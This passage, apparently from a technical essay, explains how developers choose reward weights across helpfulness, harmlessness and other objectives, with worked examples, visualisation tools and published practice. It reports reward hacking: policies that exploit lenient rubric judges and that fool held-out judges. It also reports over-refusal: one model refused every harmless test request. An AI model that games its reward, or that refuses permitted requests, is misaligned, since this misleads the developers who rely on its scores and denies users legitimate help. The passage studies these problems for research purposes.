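The validation front could not get worse as the search went on, because adding candidates never shrinks the hypervolume. But the pessimistic test front got worse between 200 and 500 settings, so a user who picked an unlucky model from the larger search could do worse than before. With a linear model, both test fronts shrank over the same interval. The study was small, used one data set and did not include language models, but the argument applies whenever a developer selects candidates by noisy scores.

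The simplest remedy is to retest the shortlisted models on new prompts and plot only the new scores. Averaging the old and new scores would keep part of the bias. Retesting sometimes reproduces little of the front. In *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011), repeated measurements of a solution on the apparent front formed a cloud of points, and the front consisted of the best outliers of such clouds. At higher noise levels, re-evaluating the selected solutions did not reproduce the front.

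### Drawing the uncertainty

On a scatter plot, the developer can draw each model as a cross whose arms show the margins of error on the two objectives. On a parallel-coordinate plot, the developer can widen each model's line into a band that shows its margins. With 200 prompts, D's band on the harmlessness axis runs from about 77 to 87 and E's from 83 to 93. The difference may still be real even though the bands overlap. If both models answered the same prompts, the margin of error on their difference could be 5.0 points, as in the table above, which is less than the gap of 6. Once the developer has narrowed the choice to a few models, it therefore helps to add a short table of paired differences to the chart.

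These margins cover uncertainty from testing the finished models, but not chance variation in training, such as from the random order of the prompts. The variation in training matters if the developer plans to read weights off the chart and train again. Measuring it requires repeating the whole sweep with different random seeds, and each repeat produces its own front.

A chart with all of these fronts drawn on top of one another quickly becomes unreadable. *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (Watanabe, 2023) provides software for an alternative, the empirical attainment surface. For every point on a chart of two objectives, the software calculates the share of runs that found a model at least as good as that point on both objectives. The chart then shows a line for the points that half of the runs reached, with a shaded band between the lines for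 a quarter and three-quarters of the runs.

Suppose a developer repeats a sweep four times. Among the models that score at least 80 on helpfulness, the highest harmlessness scores in each run are 70, 73, 74 and 78 (invented figures). Two of the four runs reached 74, so the middle line passes through 74 at that level of helpfulness, and the band runs from 73 to 78. If the developer had done only the luckiest run, they would have expected 78.

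*HW-GPT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for comparing language-model designs, uses these surfaces and argues that plotting the fronts on top of each other doesn't show how they vary. The method is practical only for two objectives at a time, and Watanabe warns that using multidimensional scaling to reduce a larger number to two may hide which solutions dominate others.

### Rewards that rise without better answers

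More prompts and seeds reduce noise, but they don't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. Reward hacking is a particular risk when the score on the chart comes from the reward used to train the model.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric (a list of weighted criteria for a good answer), and a language model judged which criteria each answer met. One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but training did not use their grades.

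With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. At each checkpoint, the team measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge that the whole panel rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge often gave full credit to answers that met only half of a criterion or mentioned the right topic without making the required point. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

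A stronger judge solved only part of the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but when it judged without them, it preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 higher than the original on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness. A chart that used the rubric score to measure helpfulness would have shown a clear improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model for each setting, and the independent judges were also language models, which may miss some of the same errors as the training judge.

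The error also affects which checkpoint looks best. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) graded an eight-billion-parameter model every 20 steps on medical questions unlike its training data. A stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. If the training judge had always been too generous by the same amount, the two curves would have run parallel. On a chart of the training judge's scores, a later checkpoint would look better than the one from step 240.

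*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect reward need not lead to a rise followed by a fall, and that adding a constant to the true reward leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. The harm comes from errors that favour some answers over others. On a Pareto front, these errors are likely to be largest at the ends, because the models there were trained under the strongest pressure to raise one reward. If 6 of F's 93 points for harmlessness came from exploiting the reward model, its real score would be 87, and E, with 88 and higher scores on everything else, would dominate it.

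The developer should therefore plot the front on held-out measures, meaning new prompts and a judge that played no part in training. A better judge may be too expensive to train on. The one Yang and colleagues had cost about 20 times as much as their training judge, so they used it only for occasional checks. Models can also fool a held-out judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained with reasoning judges also fooled the independent one, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing test. Using several judges from different families and having people read a sample of the answers gives some protection. If the developer uses the held-out judge to choose among hundreds of checkpoints, the choice will also favour models that benefit from the judge's errors, so the final check needs another measure.

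An axis may also measure something other than what its name suggests. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), "helpfulness" is a count of words up to a limit of 120 or 150. In one experiment, "harmlessness" comes from a classifier that detects toxic language rather than dangerous help. The model scored 0.999 on it before training began, which left little room for change.

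### Averages over different kinds of prompt

A score can be precise and honestly measured and still hide a reversal. Suppose that 70% of the harmlessness prompts ask openly for something dangerous and 30% disguise the request as fiction or research. The overall scores of D and E could then break down like this:

| Model (invented) | Open requests | Disguised requests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
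| D | 79 | 89 | 82 |
| E | 97 | 67 | 88 |

E scores higher than D for harmlessness on the chart but fails a third of the disguised requests. If open requests made up less than 55% of what users send, D would be the more harmless model overall. Their ranking therefore depends on the mix of prompts that someone chose for the test.

Such reversals occur in practice. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained only on helpfulness with others trained only on harmlessness. The first group did better on standard tests of helpfulness, but the second did better on adversarial tests, which penalise answers that look helpful but are misleading or imprecise. In Yang and colleagues' rubric experiments, two four-billion-parameter models had nearly equal average scores on medical questions late in training (23.2 and 23.9). At the last checkpoint,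 the first model met more of the criteria about taking account of context (34.0% to 26.7%), while the second met more of those about communication (37.0% to 33.7%).

The developer can give each important type of prompt its own axis, but this makes the chart more crowded and the scores noisier. If the 200 prompts include only 60 disguised requests, the margin of error on the difference between D and E for that type is about 14 points. The 22-point gap in the example would still exceed that margin, but a gap of 10 would not. Splitting the results into 20 types would also produce some reversals by chance, so the developer should confirm any surprising reversal on new prompts of the same type.

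## Choosing weights from a display

After plotting the candidate models, the developer has to choose one. Osika and colleagues found no standard procedure for choosing from a set of solutions. One sensible order is to set minimum levels, remove the models that miss them, compare the rest and choose one. The developer then looks for reward weights that should produce that model, retrains with them, and scores the result on fresh prompts.

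### Setting minimum levels

Suppose the developer of the eight invented models wants at least 70 for harmlessness, 75 for honesty, 72 for helpfulness and 74 for capability. Each time the developer brushes an axis of a parallel-coordinate plot from the required level upwards, fewer lines remain.

| Minimum added (invented) | Undominated models left |
|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, D, E, F, H |
| Harmlessness 70 and honesty 75 | C, D, E, F, H |
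| Helpfulness 72 | C, D, H |
| Capability 74 | C, D |

The order of the steps doesn't change the final list, but applying the minimums one at a time shows what each one removes. The last minimum removes H, which falls two points short but scores 12 points higher than D for honesty. A developer who notices this may decide that a capability score of 72 is enough.

Such a change of mind need not be a mistake if, as Cibulski (2024) argues in *Visual Analysis for Multi Attribute Choice*, people form their preferences step by step while choosing. But the developer might instead adjust the minimums until a favourite option passes. Others can notice this more easily if the developer writes down the original minimums and a reason for each change.

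Noise matters most near a cutoff, and C's honesty score is exactly the minimum of 75. If that score is a pass rate on 200 independent prompts, its margin of error is 6 points, and C would fall below the minimum on about half of all retests. A stricter rule would keep a model only if each of its scores is still above the minimum after subtracting the margin of error. If harmlessness is also a pass rate on 200 prompts, no model passes this rule, because C and D fail on honesty, H fails on harmlessness, and the other four already score below a minimum. If D's honesty score stayed at 78, it would need to be measured on about 730 prompts to pass.

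### The choice between C and D

Choosing C over D gains 6 points of helpfulness and 4 of capability, but loses 8 of harmlessness and 3 of honesty. Whether that exchange is worth making is a value judgement that the plot can't settle. Using equal weights, which puts D ahead by a quarter of a point, is also a value judgement.

Facts from outside the chart, such as how often users make harmful requests, can inform the judgement. On the harmlessness test, C mishandles 26 of every 100 harmful requests and D mishandles 18. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, C would give about 8 more unsafe answers than D per million requests. If one in 100 is harmful, it would give about 800 more. The developer still has to decide how bad those answers are compared with slightly less helpful answers to everyone else. That decision may not belong to the developer alone. Osika and colleagues define the decision-makers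 as the people responsible for the outcome, who may be one person with a mandate, a committee of stakeholders or a political body such as a city council.

### From the chosen model to the weights

A developer who chooses D can release it and needs weights only for further training, for example with more data or a newer starting model. If D came from a weighted-sum run, its training log already contains weights to start from. If D was trained using a threshold or a special mixture of prompts, repeating that method is safer than replacing it with weights that merely rank D first.

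If the developer does need new weights, many sets select D, and those near the edge of its region of winning weights are fragile. A safer set gives D the largest possible lead over its closest rival. To find it, the developer maximises m subject to

w·(v_D − v_X) ≥ m for every rival X,

where v_X is the score vector of model X and the weights w add up to 1. A standard linear-programming solver can do this immediately.

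For D, the answer is 0.5 on helpfulness, 0.5 on harmlessness and nothing on honesty or capability, which puts D one point ahead of both C and E. These weights separate the finished models well but would be a poor choice for training. The training of all eight models kept honesty and capability at reasonable levels, and a new run that rewards neither could let both fall. Requiring at least 0.1 on each objective gives weights of about 0.40, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10, in the order of the original table. D then leads C by 0.7 points and E by 0.6. Under the earlier weights of 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, D led E by only 0.2.

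These numbers are weights on test scores, which usually have different units from the training rewards. If a rise of 1 in the average reward on objective i corresponds to a rise of aᵢ points on the test, a weight of wᵢ on the test score corresponds to a reward weight proportional to wᵢ·aᵢ. The developer can estimate aᵢ by plotting rewards against test scores for the saved checkpoints. For example, if one unit of the helpfulness reward corresponds to 10 test points and one unit of the harmlessness reward corresponds to 100, equal weights of 0.4 on the scores become weights of 4 and 40 on the rewards.

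GDPO divides each reward by its standard deviation, so the weights must also be multiplied by those standard deviations. If these are typically 1.5 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, weights of 4 and 40 become 6 and 4. The same preference therefore gives harmlessness two-thirds of the weight of helpfulness under GDPO, but ten times its weight under the algorithm that doesn't divide each reward this way. Both conversions assume that the relation between reward and score is roughly linear, and reward hacking can make that assumption false.

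The calculated weights are only a first guess, so it makes sense to train with slightly higher and lower weights too, and with more than one random seed if the budget allows. The developer then scores the new models on prompts that weren't used to choose D and checks them against the minimums again. If harmlessness is 76 when the aim was 82, the developer raises its weight and repeats the cycle. One set of prompts should stay unused until the final check.

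### Starting from target scores

A developer can also start from the scores they want rather than from a model. A list of these scores is called a reference point, and the simplest way to use one is to look for the model closest to it. *Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes an earlier method by Vamplew and colleagues in which the user sets a target and training reduces the difference between the target and the average reward. The user can move the target before and during training.

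Which model is "closest" to a target can depend on how closeness is measured. The table compares two measures for four of the invented models, with targets of 70 for helpfulness, harmlessness and capability, and 75 for honesty. A negative number in the last column means that the model beats every target by at least that much.

| Model (invented) | Largest difference in either direction | Largest shortfall |
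|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 0 |
| D | 12 | −3 |
| G | 8 | 1 |
| H | 15 | 0 |

G comes closest to the target of all eight models by the first measure, even though C dominates it, because that measure counts C's extra helpfulness as an error. D comes closest by the second measure. The Chebyshev rule in Zeng's thesis uses differences in either direction but avoids this problem by setting the target slightly above the best score on each objective, so that no model can overshoot it. A developer who sets lower targets should count only shortfalls.

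A reference point picks out a model but doesn't directly provide weights for a weighted sum. The Multi-Human-Value Alignment Palette (2024) is meant to provide these weights for language models. The user sets target levels, and the algorithm solves for the weights or reports that the targets cannot be met.

The finished models show how a target can determine weights. Suppose the developer wants the highest helpfulness with harmlessness of at least 78, ignoring the other two objectives for now. If requests can be split randomly between models, the best choice is to send half to C and half to D, which averages 77 for helpfulness and 78 for harmlessness. Between C and D, each additional point of harmlessness lowers helpfulness by 6/8, or 0.75, points. The matching weights are therefore 1 for helpfulness and 0.75 for harmlessness, or 0.57 and 0.43 when scaled to add up to 1.

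A general procedure for finding such weights keeps the helpfulness weight at 1 and changes the harmlessness weight λ after each test:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(c − s)).

Here c is the target, s is the current harmlessness score and η is a small step size. At λ = 0.6 the best model is C, whose harmlessness score of 74 is below the target, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.75, the best model is D, whose score of 82 is above the target, so λ falls. It settles near 0.75, where C and D tie. A target between two models' scores always leads to such a tie, and a new training run with those weights could land on either side of the target.

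A developer can also use weights to prove that a target is out of reach. Suppose the target is 75 on helpfulness and 85 on harmlessness. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the target scores 80, while the best candidate, D, scores 78. A mixture can't score higher than its best member, so no mixture of the eight candidates can reach the target. Conversely, whenever no mixture can reach a target, some set of weights gives the target a higher score than every candidate. The proof applies only to these candidates, so a model from a better training run might still reach the target.

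### Asking what may get worse

To set a target, the user needs some idea of what is possible. Interactive methods instead let the user start from an existing model and say how they would like it to change. In NIMBUS, a well-known example, the user says which objectives should improve and which may get worse, sometimes with a limit on how much worse. The algorithm then looks for a solution that fits.

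Starting from D, for example, the developer might ask for more honesty and accept losses of up to 2 points in helpfulness, 2 in capability and 12 in harmlessness. Only H fits, with an honesty score of 90. The earlier minimums had removed H for being two points short on capability. Setting acceptable losses from a known model makes H an option again, because the developer now sees the small loss alongside the gain in honesty. The choice of starting model has a large influence, so a developer who began from A with the same limits would never reach H, which scores 18 points lower than A for helpfulness.

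Zeng's own algorithm requires less from the user, who picks a favourite from the undominated policies in each round. The algorithm then searches only for policies that beat the favourite. If their preference changes, the user can return to an older policy outside the search region. Once the favourite is on the true Pareto front, no policy can beat it, so restricting the search helps only before that point.

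Zeng tested the algorithm with an artificial user, a formula that always picked the policy with the highest utility. The algorithm reached the preferred policy faster than a non-interactive method when the formula strongly favoured one objective. In some other cases the search got stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a better one exists. The formula's preferences were also fixed, so the experiments provide little evidence about the main advantage claimed for interactive methods, that people learn what they want as they go.

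### Tools for exploring and choosing

Several programs support parts of this procedure. PAVED is a web application with an interactive parallel-coordinate plot for engineers choosing one electric-motor design from hundreds of undominated ones. Its developers refined it using real data and the help of a motor expert. Parasol is a JavaScript library for building interactive parallel-coordinate plots. Either would work for a table of language-model scores, but neither trains models.

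*ParetoLens* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser-based tool that shows both the scores of solutions and the settings that produced them. For a language model, the settings could be the reward weights and the mixture of prompts. This would help a developer see whether similar scores came from similar weights or from quite different training runs. If many weight settings lead to nearly the same scores, the developer has plenty of room for error when retraining.

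ParetoLens can also compare the solutions with a nearly exact version of the true front, which is available for benchmark problems but not for language models. The tool is aimed mainly at researchers who study search algorithms. Ma and colleagues designed it over six months with two such researchers, one of them a co-author, and evaluated it through case studies and expert interviews.

The tool closest to the whole procedure comes from robotics. *Interactive Reward Tuning* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets users choose reward weights by looking at the behaviour they lead to. The system first trains one policy that takes the weights as input, then runs it with many random weight settings. It uses t-SNE to map the recorded movements, placing similar ones close together. When the user selects a group of points, a parallel-coordinate plot shows their weights, and a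 second view shows videos and charts of the movements over time. The user then narrows the range of weights, the system samples new behaviour from that range, and the cycle repeats. Finally, the developer trains the policy further with the chosen weights.

In one example, the user wants a simulated two-legged walker to do the splits. Four rewards measure the angle between the thighs, closeness to the ground, and the straightness of the legs and torso. The map shows two clusters. In the larger one, the walker keeps its body straight and falls over, and the parallel-coordinate plot shows high weights on the two straightness rewards. The smaller cluster contains real attempts at the splits, with higher weights on thigh angle and closeness to the ground.

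Some of those attempts fail because the torso ends on the ground or the legs bend. The user can remove them by filtering on final torso height and joint angles, without watching every video, and then inspect the few remaining candidates one by one. The final weights are 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 (they add up to 1.1, but only their ratios matter).

Shi and colleagues tested the search with simulated users. Each trial had 200 random points on a flat map, one of which was the hidden favourite, and utility fell with distance from it. After 15 queries on average, users who repeatedly chose the better of two clusters reached a utility of 0.954 under one model of human error and 0.972 under another, compared with 0.929 and 0.904 for users who made pairwise comparisons. The simulation favours choosing between clusters in two ways. It assumes that distances on the map accurately reflect differences in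 behaviour, which t-SNE does not guarantee, and it counts judging a whole cluster as one query, the same as comparing two videos.

Applying the system to language models would be harder, because a person can recognise a failed split in seconds but has to read many answers to tell that a model has become evasive. Shi and colleagues note that the system depends on behaviour that can be shown visually, handles only weighted sums, and is meant for users with some skill in data analysis.

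*From Information to Choice* (Oral et al., 2023) reviewed 88 visualisation tools for decision-making and found a notable lack of tools that accommodate people's preferences or help to elicit them. People therefore turn a choice into weights mostly outside the chart.

### Experiments on how people choose

It is hard to measure whether charts lead to better choices, because there is no correct answer when people follow their own preferences. In *Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) asked participants to find the "optimal option" on scatter-plot matrices, parallel-coordinate plots, heat maps or radar charts, with varying numbers of options and dimensions. Dy explains in *Improving Design Decisions through Data Visualisations* that participants made each decision on behalf of someone else, which gave the researchers a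 standard for judging the answer.

Participants decided faster with heat maps, but no chart had a strong advantage in accuracy. The results suggested that people took only a limited number of dimensions into account, although the evidence on the effect of complexity was mixed. If there is such a limit, adding a tenth axis to a plot may only change which axes a developer ignores. People who often used charts did better, so training might help.

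Dy and colleagues measured accuracy both by rank and by score, and the two measures can differ widely. In the invented example with equal weights, C ranks third, behind D and E, but its weighted sum is only 0.25 points lower than theirs. Choosing C therefore looks like a clear error when judged by rank but almost perfect when judged by score.

*Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support* tested choices based on people's own preferences instead. Participants first answered simple questions to show that they understood the charts, then chose holiday packages using a parallel-coordinate plot, a scatter-plot matrix or a table. The researchers counted a choice as accurate if it agreed with how much the participant said each attribute mattered. The three displays did about equally well, with a slight advantage for tables, which led to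 faster decisions.

This measure of decision quality can penalise participants for learning from the chart. A participant might discover that they care more about price than they had said, and choose accordingly. The experiment would then record a less accurate decision, even though the chart had helped them. If Cibulski is right, agreement with stated preferences partly reflects how little participants learned about their own preferences.

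Parallel-coordinate plots did better in other experiments. *Evaluating Multivariate Visualizations as Multi-objective Decision Aids* compared them and a version of self-organising maps with plain tables, and found parallel-coordinate plots more effective than tables. It measured how well people understood the trade-offs, as a proxy for the quality of their decisions. In an experiment on car design, 30 participants carried out 90 tests, choosing one car out of 40 as quickly as possible. Parallel-coordinate plots did best of the three types of graph tested on an index of choice quality. These results may differ from those of the holiday experiment because of the tasks or the measures, and none of the results justifies dropping the table of scores.

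Satisfaction is a poor substitute for any of these measures. Gettinger, Kiesling and colleagues (2013), in *A Comparison of Representations for Discrete Multi-Criteria Decision Problems*, compared heat maps, parallel-coordinate plots and tables, and found that subjective and objective measures gave different results. The display affected how people made the decision, but not how well they understood the problem or how consistent they were in the long term. In the second study by Hong et al. (2021), eight people tried six interfaces for stating how much each criterion counts and described the differences in interviews. Two-dimensional controls improved several of the participants' attitudes, but this doesn't show that they chose better.

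Only one of these lines of research went on to train a model from people's feedback. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shares several authors with Interactive Reward Tuning. It replaces the t-SNE map with a circular tree of clusters, because t-SNE often failed to put similar behaviours together. Users select two groups of videos and say which is closer to what they want. The system trains a reward model on their answers, so they have no weights to set.

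In an evaluation with experts, this interface produced 86.7% more preferences than pairwise comparison. A simulation study without real users tested the value of the feedback for training, and the final policies earned 69.34% more reward on six robotics tasks. *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, a note from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, reports that simulated skeletons performed up to 60% better when people trained them with the new interface, though there were few test subjects.

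None of these experiments tested whether a chart helps people set reward weights for a language model. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compares six interfaces for collecting human feedback, three of them for language models. In two of the three, people choose the better of two responses, and one of those breaks the responses into separate claims to make the comparison easier. In the third, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, people rank between four and nine responses. People using these three interfaces judge individual responses and never see the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness across a set of models.

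## How AI developers have set weights in practice

Published accounts of reward design mostly describe trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight teams that explained how they designed their rewards. All eight started with a weighted sum, trained a driving policy, and adjusted the weights or the rewarded quantities by hand until the policy drove acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error, and then watched people design rewards this way.

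### An experiment with 30 experts

The participants were a postdoctoral researcher, 22 graduate students and seven advanced undergraduates from four American universities. All had researched reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to train an agent for a game on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

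Participants chose the training algorithm, its settings and four rewards, for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. These work like reward weights on four yes-or-no objectives. Rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1 describe the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from them. Even so, 97% of participants chose more elaborate rewards, and 53% submitted rewards for which the strategy that earned the most reward was wrong in at least one layout of the grid.

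One participant chose −1, 0.3, −0.35 and 1. With these numbers, the agent's best strategy is to drink indefinitely and never eat, even though the highest reward is for being neither hungry nor thirsty. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 on almost every step, while one that walks to the food risks a penalty if it becomes thirsty on the way. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the participants set the numbers by judging how good each condition was in itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Overlooking this accumulation matters less when a language model gets one reward for a whole answer, but it could matter for a model that earns rewards over many steps as an agent.

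Many participants also overfitted their rewards, meaning the rewards suited one training setup but did badly in others. Booth and colleagues examined 22 participants who had tried several sets of rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. The team retrained agents on every set these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22, a discarded set clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. One person discarded a set that scored 138,092 with an algorithm called DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. It is rather easy to count as overfitting on this test, though, because each person had tried about four sets, so across three algorithms the discarded sets had roughly nine chances to beat the submitted one.

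A larger experiment without participants gives stronger evidence. The team trained agents on 5,196 sets of rewards and varied the discount factor, a setting for how much future rewards count. They drew the results as a parallel-coordinate plot, with one axis for each discount factor and one line for each set of rewards. Kendall's rank correlation between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07, so a set's rank at one barely predicts its rank at the other, and about 47% of the pairs of lines cross, ignoring ties.

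The axes of that plot are training conditions rather than objectives, and Booth and colleagues used it to diagnose overfitting, not to choose a reward function. A developer could draw the same chart for candidate reward weights, with one axis for each algorithm or model size, and prefer weights whose lines stay high on every axis. The experiments used a single small game and no language models, but the comparison of GRPO and GDPO also showed that weights tuned for one algorithm can have a different effect under another.

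### A rule that switches between two rewards

Some developers of language models have avoided weights altogether. Meta used separate reward models for safety and helpfulness to train the chat version of its Llama 2 model. According to *Llama 2* (2023), each answer received only one of the two scores:

R = the safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15,

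R = the helpfulness score otherwise.

Meta chose the threshold of 0.15 to filter out unsafe answers. On its own safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe answers scored above it. Meta then rescaled the rewards to keep training stable and to balance them against the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The details above are documented, and some consequences follow from the formula. The next table gives four invented answers to prompts that Meta had not tagged.

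| Answer (invented) | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The rule ranks answer 2 above answer 1, which in a weighted sum would require a safety weight more than 30 times the helpfulness weight. It also ranks answer 3 above answer 4, which would require a safety weight less than a ninth of the helpfulness weight. No pair of weights can meet both conditions, so no weighted sum can reproduce the rule's rankings. Under the rule, safety is almost all that matters near the threshold but is irrelevant well above it.

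The rule also compares one answer's safety score with another's helpfulness score. An unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 ranks above a safe but useless one with a helpfulness score of 0.05. Because the threshold is only 0.15, this can happen only when the safe answer is very unhelpful. On tagged prompts, helpfulness doesn't affect the reward, so a useful and safe answer ranks above a bare refusal only if the safety reward model gives it a higher score.

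Meta plotted safety against helpfulness for successive versions of the model, measuring each by how often its answers beat ChatGPT's. When Meta's reward models judged the answers, the model won more than half of the comparisons on both measures after the third round of training on human feedback. When GPT-4 judged them, the margin was smaller, but the latest version still won more than 60%. The chart does not show how a different threshold would have changed the results.

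The version from the third round had also got worse at writing rhyming verse. The team noticed this by reading its output, since neither axis measured rhyme. In later rounds they added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data, which solved the problem.

### Weights fitted to a ranking

OpenAI has described a method in which a program calculates the weights. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, start with a reward model trained only on helpfulness and add a weighted sum of simple checks:

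R = R_h + w1·φ1 + … + wN·φN

Here R_h is the helpfulness score, and most of the φ terms are probabilities, estimated by another language model, that a statement about the answer is true, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. There are 18 to 23 terms, depending on whether the model should refuse the request outright, decline it with sympathy, or comply.

The team writes rules that rank kinds of answer. For a request that the model should refuse, a brief and polite refusal ranks above a judgemental one, which ranks above an answer with forbidden content. The program then looks for weights that reproduce this ranking on about 6,700 prompts with four artificial answers each. It minimises the average, over all pairs of answers with different ranks, of

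max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer)).

A pair adds nothing to this average if the better answer leads by at least 1. It adds 0.6 if the better answer leads by 0.4, and 1.4 if the better answer trails by 0.4. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

Before training the language model, the team plotted histograms of the rewards for each kind of answer. With the helpfulness reward alone, the rewards for perfect refusals, flawed refusals and forbidden content overlapped. Adding the fitted terms separated them in the right order. The team used the histograms directly in setting the weights, and would have added checks or changed the formula if the rewards had separated poorly. Because the histograms show rewards for individual answers, the team could draw them without training any candidate models.

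The team also tried setting weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal answer down to −1 for forbidden content, and then multiplied them all by ten. This gave them more influence relative to the helpfulness score, which was not rescaled. The share of refusals in the ideal style rose from 2.9% to 67.5%, while safety and over-refusal each changed by less than three percentage points. With the fitted weights, the share was 76.7%. Models trained with the fitted weights also refused fewer harmless requests than those trained with hand-set weights, but were somewhat less safe.

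OpenAI's main chart plots safety against the share of harmless requests the model does not refuse, with arrows from each model's starting point to its position after reinforcement learning. The chart leaves out refusal style, so the tenfold change in the hand-set weights would look minor on such a chart, although it transformed how the model refused.

Human evaluators compared three larger models without knowing which was which:

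| Training | Safe answers | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.64% | 98.13% |
| Human safety data added | 100% | 84.70% |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.27% | 97.01% |

On these figures, no model dominates another. Mu and colleagues rank them by F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two columns. The rule-based model comes first with 97.1, followed by helpfulness data only with 95.8 and human safety data with 91.7. Using F1 is a value judgement, but the rule-based model also comes first in a weighted sum of the two columns for any safety weight between about 0.24 and 0.82.

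The training data also had a large effect. In the team's first attempt with human safety data, the model refused every harmless request in the test set because its reward model's training data included too few examples of refusals that people had marked as bad. Only 1% of that training data was safety data. Changing the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer also shifted the balance between safety and over-refusal.

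### Stated weights, 2024 to 2026

Exact weights appear in a paper from NVIDIA. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had people rate answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities and trained a reward model to predict the ratings. They combined three of the five into what they call a goodness score:

0.65·helpfulness + 0.8·correctness + 0.45·coherence

The other two, complexity and verbosity, have no weight. The team chose these weights because they best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. The weights therefore reflect the preferences built into that benchmark and its mix of prompts.

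The weights look more precise than they are. In the data set, the ratings for helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 and nearly the same spread. If the team had swapped their weights of 0.65 and 0.8, the weighted sum of the two would have had a correlation of more than 0.999 with the original. Coherence has 24% of the total weight, but its ratings vary about half as much as the others because nearly all the answers were coherent. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its ratings gives coherence about 14% of the total influence. This is a rough estimate based on people's ratings, and the reward model's predictions may vary differently.

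Wang and colleagues used the goodness score with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and with iterative Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). For iterative DPO, they had the model write ten answers to each prompt and trained it to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
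|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 7.96 | 0.6025 | 32.87 | 39.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 0.6328 | 29.17 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.5629 | 33.17 | 39.9 |

Correctness has the largest weight, yet PPO lowered the score on TruthfulQA, the team's measure of correctness. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format of that test. Iterative DPO did much better on TruthfulQA with the same weights. But it also used different prompts and started from a model already trained on pairs chosen for helpfulness, so the algorithm may not explain the whole difference.

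For a third method, SteerLM, the team set target scores instead of weights, as in Rewards-in-Context. They asked for the maximum of 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but only 2 on complexity and verbosity, because asking for 4 on those produced worse answers. A developer can't use a fixed weight on verbosity to aim for a moderate amount, since the weight always favours either more or less. On a parallel-coordinate plot, an objective with a moderate target would also break the rule that higher means better, unless the developer replaced the score with its closeness to the target.

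More recent papers have also published simple combinations of rewards. In one experiment in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), the reward on harmless prompts was the plain average of two scores, one from a reward model that favours helpful answers and one from GPT-5-mini, which judged whether the answer was a refusal. Other examples are the AgentDoG 1.5 weights and DeepSeek-R1's sum of rewards, both described earlier.

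### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

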